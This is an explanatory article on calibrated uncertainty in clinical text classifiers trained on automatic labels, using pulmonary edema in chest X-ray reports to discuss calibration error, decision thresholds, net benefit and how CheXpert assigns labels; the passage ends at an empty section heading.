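# Calibrated uncertainty in clinical text classifiers trained on automatic labels

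## What the systems do and what calibrated confidence means

A clinical text classifier is a program that sorts notes from patients' records, such as radiology reports and discharge summaries, by diagnosis. Researchers use classifiers to find patients for a study without reading every chart, and hospitals could use them to move urgent cases up a queue or to support treatment decisions. Most current classifiers are machine-learning models that learn how wording relates to diagnosis from thousands of labelled notes. Having clinicians label the notes is expensive, so developers often use a second program, an automatic labeller. The finished classifier attaches a probability to each diagnosis, and anyone who acts on that probability may be relying on labels that no clinician has checked.

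Liu, Seedat and Ive (2024) used pulmonary edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, as a test case in *Modeling disagreement in automatic data labeling for semi-supervised learning*. They chose it from the diagnoses in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-ray reports, partly because many reports mention it and partly because two common labellers disagree about it comparatively often.

### From report to decision

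*Hesitation is defeat?* (Manzo and Ive, 2025) includes a report from the same collection that shows where the difficulty starts. The radiologist describes an abnormality in the central parts of both lungs that worsened and then improved over 24 hours, thinks atypical pneumonia is the better explanation, and adds that "edema is not excluded".

A labeller processes this text first. The two labellers here, CheXpert and NegBio, apply hand-written rules to each mention of a disease and the words around it. CheXpert marks a disease as positive when the report affirms it, negative when the report denies it and uncertain when the report mentions it with doubt (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021, *VisualCheXbert*). It leaves the label blank when the report never mentions the disease. For the report above, CheXpert labels edema as uncertain and NegBio labels it as negative.

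Only 65,833 of the 227,827 labelled reports in MIMIC-CXR have an edema label. The rest are blank, which does not prove that those patients had no edema, since radiologists leave things out for brevity. A developer who trains on the 65,833 has a model for reports that mention edema, and should be wary of using it on reports that don't.

Next the developer treats one labeller's output as the correct answers (both studies used CheXpert's) and trains a model to match them as closely as possible. The labeller could process new reports itself, but CheXpert gives only a category, whereas the model gives probabilities and may also handle wording that the rules don't cover.

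Suppose the model's output for a new report is 15% positive, 60% uncertain and 25% negative. Its confidence, the probability of the class it predicts, is 60%. That figure concerns the text: it is the model's estimate that CheXpert would label the report uncertain. The patient's chance of edema is a different quantity, and getting from one to the other takes an extra step:

P(edema | report) = Σ P(label | report) × P(edema | label), summed over the three labels.

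The last factor has to come from trusted labels, which qualified clinicians assign under a stated protocol. If clinicians found edema in 90% of the reports with a positive label, 40% of the uncertain ones and 5% of the negative ones, the patient's probability of edema would be 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.05, or about 39%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the label captures everything in the report that bears on edema. Manzo and Ive avoided the three-way output by recoding every uncertain label as positive or negative before training. This choice determines what the model's probability means. If uncertain labels count as positive, the model may assign a probability of 95% to a report that plainly expresses doubt about edema.

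The probability then informs a choice among three actions. If it is above a decision threshold, which depends on how much harm each kind of error does, the clinician treats the patient or orders a test. If it is well below the threshold, the clinician does neither. If it falls in between, or looks unreliable, the system can refer the case to a human reviewer.

### Four things called uncertainty

The literature uses one word for several things, and a measurement of one of them need not reveal much about the others.

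The author's hedge is the doubt a radiologist expresses in a report. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, found hedges in 102 (16.5%) of 618 mentions of pulmonary edema. They had four language models compare hedged sentences in pairs, ranked the sentences by how certain they sounded, and used two radiologists' estimates to turn the ranking into probabilities. For edema, the probabilities ranged from 0.10 to 0.84, all of which CheXpert's scheme labels "uncertain".

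Those figures measure what the wording conveys, which may differ from how often patients had edema. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) studied the latter using 2,662 pairs of X-ray and CT reports from one Boston hospital, treating the more detailed CT as the truth. Radiologists were overconfident about edema, and the correction the team derived replaced "present" and "likely" with "may" in some reports. A language model extracted the findings and was less accurate on the CT reports, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the direction is right, even a classifier that reads every report perfectly will inherit some of the radiologists' overconfidence.

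Labeller disagreement means that two programs assign different labels to the same note. CheXpert and NegBio disagree on 2,351 of the 65,833 edema reports, just under 4%. Sometimes they disagree because the report really does hedge, as in the one above. Sometimes the disagreement is an unintended effect of the labelling rules. Manzo and Ive found reports that deny edema outright but describe the heart size as borderline, and NegBio had labelled many of them uncertain, probably because of the word "borderline". The two programs can also agree on a wrong label, because CheXpert builds on NegBio and they can share a mistake.

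A classifier's predictive uncertainty has two parts. Data uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the notes themselves, so more training data can't remove it. For example, collecting more reports won't settle whether a patient whose edema "is not excluded" has it. Model uncertainty is doubt about which model fits the data, and more or better data can reduce it. It tends to be high for reports written in a style that is rare in the training set. Liu and colleagues write that they eliminated data uncertainty from their training set by using CheXpert's labels alone. This seems too strong, because using one labeller removes conflicts between labels but leaves the ambiguous notes and CheXpert's own errors.

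Clinicians also disagree with one another. A common measure of agreement is kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no more than chance would produce. In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), radiologists read the same X-rays independently, and kappa was 0.92 for a collapsed lung, 0.71 for edema and 0.30 for pneumonia. Clinicians disagree about written reports too. In *Extraction of clinical data on major pulmonary diseases from unstructured radiologic reports* (Park, Huh and colleagues, 2024), three lung specialists labeled the same reports. Their agreement on X-ray reports ranged from 0.38 to 0.94 depending on the disease and the hospital, and edema was among the diagnoses where it varied most.

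Agreement is lowest between labels based on the report and labels based on the image. Jain and colleagues found a kappa for edema between 0.34 and 0.49 in that comparison, depending on whether they counted uncertain labels as misses or as matches. In 49 of 500 cases the report reader marked edema and the majority of five image readers did not. Often the report's author had seen earlier films and wrote that the edema had "decreased", while the image readers, without those films, saw too little to mark it. A trusted label for edema can therefore record either what the report states or what the lungs contain, and a study has to pick one.

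### Confidence and calibration

A model's confidence is useful if it matches how often the model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Y is the true class, Ŷ the predicted class and P̂ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Wang and colleagues state the condition for the probability of disease instead: among patients to whom a radiologist gives a 30% chance of pneumonia, 30% should have it. Decisions about treatment turn on the disease, so this second form is usually the one that matters in a clinic.

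No finite sample can test the condition at every value of p, so researchers usually group predictions with similar probabilities and compare each group's average probability with the observed frequency. The table does this for an invented classifier and 1,000 invented reports. The classifier predicts edema whenever it assigns edema a probability above 50%.

| Stated probability of edema | Reports | Edema present | Observed frequency | Confidence in predicted class | Predictions correct |
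|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 70% | 90% |
| 1% | 800 | 24 | 3% | 99% | 97% |

In the top row the classifier is overconfident by 15 points, the amount by which its confidence exceeds the share of correct predictions. The 60% row is calibrated. In the 30% row the classifier is underconfident, since it predicts no edema with 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time. The bottom row is overconfident by only two points, but 24 patients have edema, compared with the eight expected from the stated probability. A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability, and a calibrated model's points lie on its diagonal.

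Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of reports in group m, n the total, accₘ the share of correct predictions and confₘ the average confidence. The invented classifier's ECE is 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.041. The value is low because 800 easy reports dilute the errors on the harder ones, which is a weakness of the measure. The largest single gap, which Guo and colleagues call maximum calibration error, is 0.20.

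ECE can also hide the direction of an error. If the classifier gives 100 more reports a 10% probability of edema and none of the patients has it, the classifier is 90% confident in predicting no edema and is correct every time. Grouping by confidence alone pools these reports with those in the top row, where 75 of 100 predictions were correct. The gap shrinks to 2.5 points, although the classifier overstated the probability of edema in both sets.

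Log loss works report by report and needs no groups:

Log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Log loss uses the probability that the model gave to the true class yᵢ of each report xᵢ. A probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the loss, and a probability near 0 adds a great deal. In the example, the 24 missed patients in the bottom row account for 46% of the total. The expected loss is lowest only when the model predicts the true probabilities. Liu and colleagues call the same quantity negative log predictive probability and interpret a low value as a sign of more confident predictions, which is true only if the model is confident in the right class.

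### Why accuracy and ranking can mislead

The most familiar scores for a classifier are accuracy and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, and AUROC is the chance that a random report with edema gets a higher probability than a random report without it. The next table shows both scores for the invented classifier and for three other sets of probabilities on the same 1,000 reports.

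| Probabilities | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated in the table above | 92.6% | 0.88 | 0.041 | 0.240 |
| Replaced by the observed frequencies | 92.6% | 0.88 | 0 | 0.214 |
| As stated, divided by 100 | 86.6% | 0.88 | 0.133 | 0.757 |
| 13.4% for every report | 86.6% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.394 |

Correcting every probability leaves accuracy and AUROC unchanged, because no report crosses the 50% threshold and the ranking of reports stays the same. Dividing every probability by 100 also leaves AUROC unchanged. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies this division to an ovarian cancer model, with the result that women at extreme risk would be advised against advanced surgery. Here, it turns a 90% probability of edema into 0.9%. The classifier then predicts no edema for every patient,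 but its accuracy still looks respectable because most patients have none.

The last row shows the opposite failure. A program that gives every report the overall frequency of edema has no calibration error but cannot tell patients apart. Log loss penalises this fault and the others, but a single log loss figure does not show which fault is present. For that reason, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC together with a calibration plot and a measure of clinical benefit. However, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, studies of machine-learning prediction models omit calibration more often than any other measure.

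Training a classifier for accuracy does not ensure that its probabilities are calibrated. Guo and colleagues tracked an image classifier during training and saw its error on test images fall from 29% to 27% while its log loss on them got worse. They found that neural networks of that time were generally overconfident. However, *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which newer designs, including Vision Transformers, were both accurate and well calibrated.

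All of these measures need true answers. If an automatic labeller supplies the answers, they measure agreement with the labeller instead. Suppose CheXpert supplied the 75 positives in the top row of the first table, but clinicians would confirm only 60 of them and find no edema in the row's other 25 cases. The gap in that row would then be 30 points instead of 15, and no one could detect this from the automatic labels alone.

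### The argument for referral

Liu and colleagues note that clinicians' labels are so expensive that developers commonly train on automatic ones, and that models trained this way tend to overfit, reproducing peculiarities of their training data that do not carry over to new cases. Missing a disease is also usually worse than raising a false alarm, so they argue that overconfidence and underconfidence should be judged separately. A model for clinical use should therefore estimate its own uncertainty well, with less confidence in the predictions it gets wrong, and uncertain cases should go to further screening or a human expert. As a further test, they propose that a good model should be less confident where CheXpert and NegBio disagree.

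The argument first appeared in a 2022 preprint, *Modeling Disagreement in Automatic Data Labelling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, which also says that such models should only assist medical experts, and only after systematic validation.

Several steps in this argument are open to question. Liu and colleagues state the tendency to overfit as background, without arguing for it, and overfitting to a labeller's habits may not produce the same errors as overfitting to random mistakes. Their test assumes that disagreement between two related sets of rules marks the cases where the diagnosis is uncertain, and they had no clinicians' labels to check this. Referring a case helps only if the reviewer can find out more than the model could. A doctor given only the sentence "edema is not excluded" is in much the same position as the classifier, and would need to see the X-ray, the earlier films or the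 patient.

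## Why overconfidence and underconfidence carry different costs

Whether to treat a patient for edema depends on both the probability of edema and the harm each kind of mistake would do. The two harms are rarely equal. A patient whose edema goes untreated may struggle to breathe and get worse before anyone checks again. A patient without edema who gets the usual treatment, a drug that makes the body shed water, may become dehydrated, and the real cause of the symptoms goes untreated for longer.

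### From costs to a decision threshold

Call the cost of a missed case C_FN (FN for false negative) and the cost of a false alarm C_FP (FP for false positive), and count a correct decision as costing nothing. If the probability of edema is p, acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN exceeds (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

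p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The decision threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a missed case. If a missed case is 9 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to express the harms in money or years of life. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, so a program that reports edema whenever the probability passes 50% treats them as equally harmful, whether or not its developer intended that.

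The idea comes from the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the original derivation. B is how much better off treatment leaves a patient who has the disease, H is how much worse off it leaves a patient who does not, and the threshold is 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the cost of a missed case and H is the cost of a false alarm. A B of 9 and an H of 1 again give a threshold of 10%. Defining the costs as differences also accounts for the side effects of correct treatment.

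In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer later added a diagnostic test to the choice, which produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and in between orders the test and bases the decision on the result. Sending a case to a human reviewer is a third option similar to testing.

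Each action has its own probability threshold. In *Calibration of risk prediction models*, Van Calster and Vickers give the example of a 10% threshold for further cancer tests, because a delayed diagnosis is far worse than an unnecessary test, and a higher threshold for chemotherapy to prevent a recurrence. For edema, a bedside ultrasound scan would have a lower threshold than a strong drug, but the same calibrated probability can be used for both decisions.

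The derivation assumes that a missed case does the same harm whatever the probability of disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that this assumption fails when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, as with recurrent blood clots, and they derive a separate threshold for such cases. Edema in a radiology report is a condition the patient has now, so the classic formula fits better, though perhaps not perfectly. If hedged reports tend to describe milder edema, a miss does less harm when the probability is intermediate.

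### Two errors of the same size

With a cost of 9 for a missed case and 1 for an unnecessary action, a clinician who follows the stated probability acts whenever it is above 10%. The table shows what happens when that probability is wrong.

| True risk | Stated risk | Decision | Expected cost of that decision | Expected cost of the alternative | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | Do nothing | 1.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
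| 5% | 20% | Act | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 90% | Act | 0.40 | 5.40 | 0 |

The errors in the top two rows are both 15 percentage points, so they count equally toward ECE, but the understated risk does twice as much harm. The error in the bottom row is twice as large but does no harm, because the clinician would have acted anyway.

When an error pushes the stated risk across the threshold, the loss is the distance from the true risk to the threshold times the sum of the two costs. A true risk of 20% is 10 points above the threshold and a true risk of 5% is only 5 points below it, which explains the factor of two. Each point of distance adds the same loss on either side. The asymmetry arises because a low threshold leaves far more room above it than below it. The worst understatement, in which the clinician ignores a certain case, loses 9, and the worst overstatement loses 1. With a threshold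 of 90%, these figures would swap.

Log loss penalizes the two 15-point errors differently, adding about 0.14 for the understated risk and 0.09 for the overstated one. That difference comes from the shape of the logarithm, and it would be the same if false alarms were the worse mistake.

The cost of a miscalibrated prediction depends on whether the classifier overstates or understates the probability of disease, and overconfidence can mean either. An overconfident classifier understates the risk of edema when it predicts a probability below 50% and overstates it when it predicts one above 50%. Since most patients in most settings don't have the disease in question, overconfidence in a clinical classifier will often mean false reassurance.

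Overestimating and underestimating risk also harm different people. According to *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, overestimated risk leads doctors to treat people who will not benefit, and underestimated risk leads them not to treat people who would. For a patient with edema, an underestimate means a late diagnosis or none. Underestimates are also harder to notice, because nobody orders the test that would reveal them. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, add that patients see these numbers too, so a wrong one can cause needless anxiety or false hope.

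Overstated risk can also overwhelm clinicians. Suppose the hypothetical classifier from the previous section had given its 800 easy reports a 12% probability of edema instead of 1%. At a 10% threshold, clinicians would have to respond to all 1,000 reports instead of 200. Catching the 24 missed cases would reduce the total loss by 216 (9 per case), but the 776 additional false alarms would increase it by 776 (1 each). This calculation assumes that clinicians give the last false alarm as much attention as the first, which is unlikely with five times as many reports to respond to.

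### Net benefit

To judge a classifier by its decisions, one has to add up costs like these over many patients. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a way to do this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They started from the threshold instead of the costs. If a patient would accept treatment at a 10% chance of disease but not at 9%, that patient is treating a missed case as about nine times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold t therefore already contains the exchange rate between the two mistakes, and net benefit uses it:

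Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

The clinician acts on TP patients with the disease and FP patients without it, out of n patients in total. At a threshold of 10%, t / (1 − t) is one ninth, so nine false alarms cancel out one case found. Van Calster and Vickers explain a threshold of 20% as a clinician's rule of doing at most five biopsies to find one cancer. Net benefit equals the share of patients with the disease minus the average cost per patient divided by C_FN, so the decisions with the lowest cost have the highest net benefit.

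A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold and compares the model with acting on everyone and acting on no one. The table gives this comparison at four thresholds for the same invented classifier, with figures per 1,000 reports.

| Decision threshold | Probabilities as stated | Replaced by observed frequencies | Act on every report | Act on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 108.2 | 116.3 | 116.3 | 0 |
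| 10% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 37.8 | 0 |
| 20% | 87.5 | 93.8 | −82.5 | 0 |
| 80% | −25.0 | 0 | −3,330.0 | 0 |

At a 10% threshold, the classifier's errors do not reduce net benefit. The group predicted at 30% has a real risk of 10%, so acting and not acting on it have equal net benefit, and every other group falls on the correct side of the threshold. At 2%, the classifier does worse than acting on everyone, because it dismisses 800 reports whose real risk is 3%. At 80%, a threshold that would suit only a drastic treatment, it does worse than acting on no one. The top group's real risk is 75%, and its 25 false alarms, each weighted four times as heavily as a true case, outweigh its 75 true cases. Dividing every probability by 100, the change that AUROC could not detect, would reduce net benefit to zero at all four thresholds, since no report would reach even 2%.

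Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, proves that, in general, a model beats acting on no one exactly when the patients it flags have an observed rate of disease above the threshold, and it beats acting on everyone exactly when the patients it does not flag have a rate below the threshold. So if a decision curve falls below one of these two policies, we can tell which group of patients has the wrong probabilities. Hoessly considers this good news in a way, because recalibrating a model is usually much easier than making it better at telling patients apart.

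### What miscalibration does to net benefit

Van Calster and Vickers simulated sets of 500,000 patients with known true risks, then distorted those risks without changing the ranking of patients, so the AUROC stayed the same. Every distortion lowered net benefit. Some made the model harmful, which they define as worse than one of the two simple policies. This happened when the model understated risk at thresholds below the disease frequency, and when it overstated risk at thresholds above it. The damage was smaller for models that separated patients well and for thresholds near the disease frequency.

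In the simulations, probabilities that were too extreme (too near 0 or 1) could be harmful at thresholds both above and below the disease frequency. Probabilities that were too timid (too near the average) made the model less useful but never harmful. This is because, as the stated risks bunch together around the average, more of them fall on the same side of any given threshold, so the model moves towards treating everyone alike, which is one of the simple policies. This is probably the strongest general reason to fear overconfidence more than underconfidence. It applies only to models whose average risk is about right, since a timid model that is also wrong on average can be harmful.

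Real models show the same failures. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that turn out to contain only benign tissue. Van Calster and Vickers used data from 150 Norwegian patients, 52% of whom had benign tissue, to build a model that predicts it, and tested the model on 315 patients in Indiana, where the figure was 27%. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the predictions were too extreme. At thresholds up to 15%, the model was worse than assuming benign tissue in everyone, and between 65% and 90% it was worse than assuming it in no one. Recalibration removed both problems, but they recalibrated on the same Indiana patients they tested on, so this result is optimistic. They also cite a British version of the Framingham heart-risk score that overstated ten-year risk in a population where 6.6% of women and 8.7% of men developed the disease. That score was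 harmful at thresholds of about 20% and higher.

A model can be useful without being calibrated everywhere. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that, if a higher score always goes with a higher rate of disease, no recalibration can improve the net benefit of a model that is already calibrated at the threshold in use. Most of the effort spent checking an edema classifier should therefore go into the range around the thresholds that clinicians might use, not into the hundreds of reports that plainly state there is no edema.

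### The dispute over pessimistic predictions

Liu and colleagues argue for judging overconfidence and underconfidence separately, and suggest in passing that pessimistic predictions may be necessary for detecting rare conditions early. They don't explain exactly what they mean or test the idea. They probably mean that a model should state a risk of disease somewhat higher than the evidence supports.

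A classifier trained on a hundred healthy patients for every sick one will seldom give the disease a probability above 50%, even when the notes look suspicious. With a 50% cut-off, it misses most cases. Raising its probabilities would catch more of them.

For a single decision where the consequences of each type of error are fixed, lowering the cut-off has the same effect as inflating the predicted probabilities. Suppose a developer multiplies the predicted odds of disease by nine for every patient. A patient with a true risk of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, now has predicted odds of 1 to 1, or a stated risk of 50%. Acting on inflated probabilities above 50% therefore selects the same patients as acting on calibrated probabilities above 10%.

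Inflating a probability to allow for the harm of a miss leads to the same decisions as lowering the threshold on a calibrated probability only until something changes. A clinician who is told 50% can't tell that the odds have been multiplied by nine to make this allowance. If the clinician then applies a 10% threshold, the allowance is counted twice and the real threshold becomes 1.2%, as if a miss were 81 times as bad as a false alarm. If the hospital uses the same model for a riskier treatment with a 30% threshold, it will treat patients whose true risk is as low as 4.5%. The right threshold also varies between patients. In the formula of Djulbegovic and colleagues, a patient who gives the harms of treatment twice the usual weight has twice the threshold. With a calibrated probability, the clinician can compare the same number with a different threshold for each patient, and a committee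 can see the assumed harms and argue about them. If the probability is inflated, someone has to discover the inflation and undo it first.

The rarity of a disease does not justify overstating risk either. Disease frequency is not part of the threshold formula, and a calibrated model's probabilities already account for it. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, a threshold of 10% is well above the disease frequency, so overstating risk can make a model worse than no model. Each false alarm does little harm, but there are 99 healthy patients for every sick one. Understating risk at that threshold wastes the model's value, but the patients it flags still have a high enough rate of disease to justify acting. Understating risk becomes the worse error only if a miss is more than about 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold below 1%.

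Developers of clinical prediction models often rebalance their training data by discarding healthy patients, duplicating sick ones or generating artificial sick ones (a method called SMOTE) until both groups are equally large. This inflates the predicted probability of the rarer class, though few developers intend it to. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested rebalancing on data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. Rebalancing overstated the odds of cancer roughly fourfold, while AUROC stayed at about 0.80.

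At a cut-off of 50%, the model without rebalancing found 31% of the cancers. Rebalancing raised this to around 70% but lowered the share of benign tumours correctly cleared from 96% to about 75%. Keeping the original model and lowering its cut-off to 19% had much the same effect. But at thresholds of 30% and above, the rebalanced models had a lower net benefit than treating nobody, and the team warns that these models would send too many women to specialist cancer surgeons.

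Andersen and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with outcome frequencies from under 2% to 35%. Rebalancing lowered AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01 and worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews more of this work, including simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration could not always repair the damage. None of the 71 empirical studies it collected reports a calibration measure, so developers who rebalance may often not know how it has affected their probabilities.

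*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model for a rare and serious outcome, large coronary aneurysms in patients with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that mostly affects children. After oversampling, the model predicted about 18 times as many aneurysms as occurred. A simple recalibration brought the ratio of observed to expected cases to 1.00, although with so few cases the interval ran from 0.50 to 2.00. The recalibrated model beat both simple policies at thresholds from 1% to 28%. Clinicians could therefore use a low threshold for early detection without inflating the probabilities.

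Most of these models use tables of measurements as input rather than text. This difference should matter little, because the inflation comes from changing the proportion of cases in the training data, and a developer can do that just as easily with radiology reports.

If a hospital's software has a fixed 50% cut-off that nobody can change, inflating the probabilities may be the only way to account for the different costs of misses and false alarms, though it would be better to fix the software. Estimates for rare conditions rest on few cases and may be badly off, but clinicians should still use the average risk rather than the worse end of the range, because expected cost rises in a straight line with risk. For example, if a patient's risk is equally likely to be 2% or 14%, the average is 8%, and with a 10% threshold the clinician should not act. Someone who would act anyway considers a miss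 worse than nine false alarms, and should lower the threshold.

A safety margin can still make sense if a system needs a guarantee against understating the danger, as long as the margin stays separate from the probability. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) proposes one for programs that ask a patient questions and then commit to a diagnosis. The program estimates the clinical loss from stopping now, which combines the chance of a wrong main diagnosis with the omission of other conditions it should have listed. The method measures how far these estimates fell short of the actual loss on cases held out from training, and uses the shortfalls to set a margin that can only raise the estimate. The guarantee holds on average over new cases at a fixed point in the conversation, not for each patient.

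### Scores that weigh direction and cost

Calibration error does not reflect whether a prediction is overconfident or underconfident, what consequences the error has, or how far it is from the decision threshold. Several recent proposals address one or two of these problems.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without sorting predictions into groups, by fitting a recalibrated version of the model and measuring how much better it does under a suitable loss. It also splits the error exactly into overconfidence and underconfidence, so a hospital could weight one more heavily than the other. However, this weighting would still penalize errors that change no decision, such as reporting a 60% probability as 90% when the decision threshold is 10%.

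Martin-Maroto (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, focuses on overconfidence. He shows that ECE can stay small however large the risk from overconfidence becomes, partly because it weights a gap between confidence and accuracy the same at every level of confidence. His alternative, the Calibrated Size Ratio, equals 1 for a perfectly calibrated model and comes with a probability that expresses the evidence for overconfidence. On fifteen real datasets, he found that standard recalibration methods can leave risky patterns of confidence in place. The ratio uses only the model's confidence that its prediction is correct, so it treats an overconfident "edema" and an overconfident "no edema" alike, although a clinician would see them differently.

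*MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Clinical Uncertainty Score for language models that weights each calibration gap by the severity of the question. Keyword rules assign the weights, which range from 1.0 for routine questions to 3.0 for matters such as diagnosis and drug doses. Across 739 combinations of model, method and question type, the score correlated strongly (0.88) with the rate of confident errors on high-severity questions. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same severity weights helped to define those errors. The score is meant to penalise overconfidence, but it uses the absolute size of each gap, so it would treat the two 15-point errors in the edema example the same. The tests used medical exam questions, which involve no patient or treatment threshold.

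The statistician Mark Schervish showed that any score that rewards honest probabilities, including log loss and the Brier score, is a weighted average of the harm from wrong decisions at many thresholds. The scores differ only in how they weight the thresholds. The ordinary Brier score weights them all equally, so a threshold of 90% counts as much as one of 10%, even if no clinician would wait for a 90% probability before acting. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) builds on this result by replacing the equal weights with a distribution that reflects what is known about the relative harm of misses and false alarms in a particular clinical setting. If everyone agrees that a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm, all the weight goes on a threshold of 12.5% and the score reduces to net benefit.

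Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, do something similar with log loss. They fix the ratio of costs, let the frequency of the disease vary between limits that experts can supply, and average net benefit over that range. The resulting score is log loss with the probabilities clipped to a band, so moving a prediction further outside the band doesn't change the score. The score is in units of cases found, which lets a developer compare the loss from poor calibration with the loss from poor separation of patients.

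In one example, a model predicted deaths in American intensive care units. AUROC was higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. The sample was too small for firm conclusions about the groups, but the example shows how a model could be poorly calibrated for one group of patients and well calibrated for another.

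### Unknown and disputed costs

All of this depends on knowing how harmful each kind of error is, and often nobody knows. Clinicians disagree about how bad it is to miss a case of edema, patients disagree with clinicians, and the harm of a needless test depends on what else the staff could have been doing. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that the threshold model has had limited use in practice partly because the thresholds it produces seemed implausibly far from those doctors apply.

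When people disagree about the costs of errors, the usual reply is that exact costs are unnecessary. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) stress in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* that decision curves need only the data used to test the model, not outside estimates of costs or preferences. Analysts compute net benefit at all thresholds that reasonable people might choose. If one model is best at all of them, the disagreement does not affect the choice of model.

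In the invented edema example, one clinician thinks a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 20%, and another thinks it is nine times as bad, which gives 10%. At either threshold, the classifier does better than acting on every report or acting on none, so both clinicians can use it even though they disagree about whom to treat. A third clinician who thinks a miss is 49 times as bad, which gives a threshold of 2%, would do better to act on every report until someone recalibrates the classifier. After recalibration, the classifier would match that policy at 2% and do at least as well as before at 10% and 20%.

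Somebody still has to choose the range of plausible thresholds over which to compare net benefit, and Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the thresholds have no basis in the harms and benefits of a specific action. If two models' net benefit curves cross inside that range, people who disagree about costs have to settle the matter or use different models. Flores and colleagues tried letting the cost ratio vary with disease frequency, but the formulas became too opaque to be practical. Like the other measures, net benefit needs trusted labels, and errors in automatic labels also affect the classifier's probabilities.

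According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, still only a few machine-learning models in cardiac surgery have been evaluated with decision curves, and for most published models in that field there is no evidence that using them would improve decisions.

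## How rules, ontologies and language models label clinical notes

A classifier learns to reproduce its training labels, including their mistakes. When a program assigns those labels, the mistakes depend on how the program works. Some programs apply hand-written rules, some match the text to a medical ontology (a structured catalogue of medical concepts and their names), and some are language models. Many combine two or more of these methods.

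### CheXpert's three stages

In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) describe a labeller they built at Stanford University for a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. It labels 14 observations, including edema, from the impression, the part of a report that summarises the main findings.

The program first finds mentions of each observation by searching for phrases from a long list. Radiologists compiled the list by hand to cover the different ways their colleagues refer to each observation.

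Then it classifies each mention. It parses the sentence to work out which words depend on which, and checks the mention against three groups of rules in order: some hedges, then negations, then the remaining hedges. The first group with a match determines the label. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.

The order matters for a phrase such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (a pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse). One negation rule treats whatever follows "exclude" as absent, so if the program applied it first, it would label the pneumothorax negative, although the radiologist thinks it may be there. Because "cannot exclude" is in the first group of hedges, the program labels the mention uncertain and never reaches the negation rule. NegBio's lack of such a first group would explain why it labelled edema negative in the report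 that said it was "not excluded", while CheXpert labelled it uncertain.

Finally, the program combines the mentions into one label per observation. A single positive mention makes the label positive. If no mention is positive, any uncertain mention makes the label uncertain, and if all the mentions are negative, the label is negative. An impression that denies edema in one sentence and suspects it in another therefore gets an uncertain label for edema. One misclassified mention can also make a whole report positive for an observation.

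The most common label for edema is blank, because the impression often doesn't mention it. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) counted the labels for 190,460 of the Stanford reports and found that edema was blank in 59%, positive in 26%, negative in 8% and uncertain in 6%. Irvin and colleagues' table gives about 68% negative and has no blank column, so it appears to count blanks as negative. If a model is trained on labels counted that way, its negative examples include about seven reports that don't mention edema for every one that rules it out.

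### NegBio and the 2019 test

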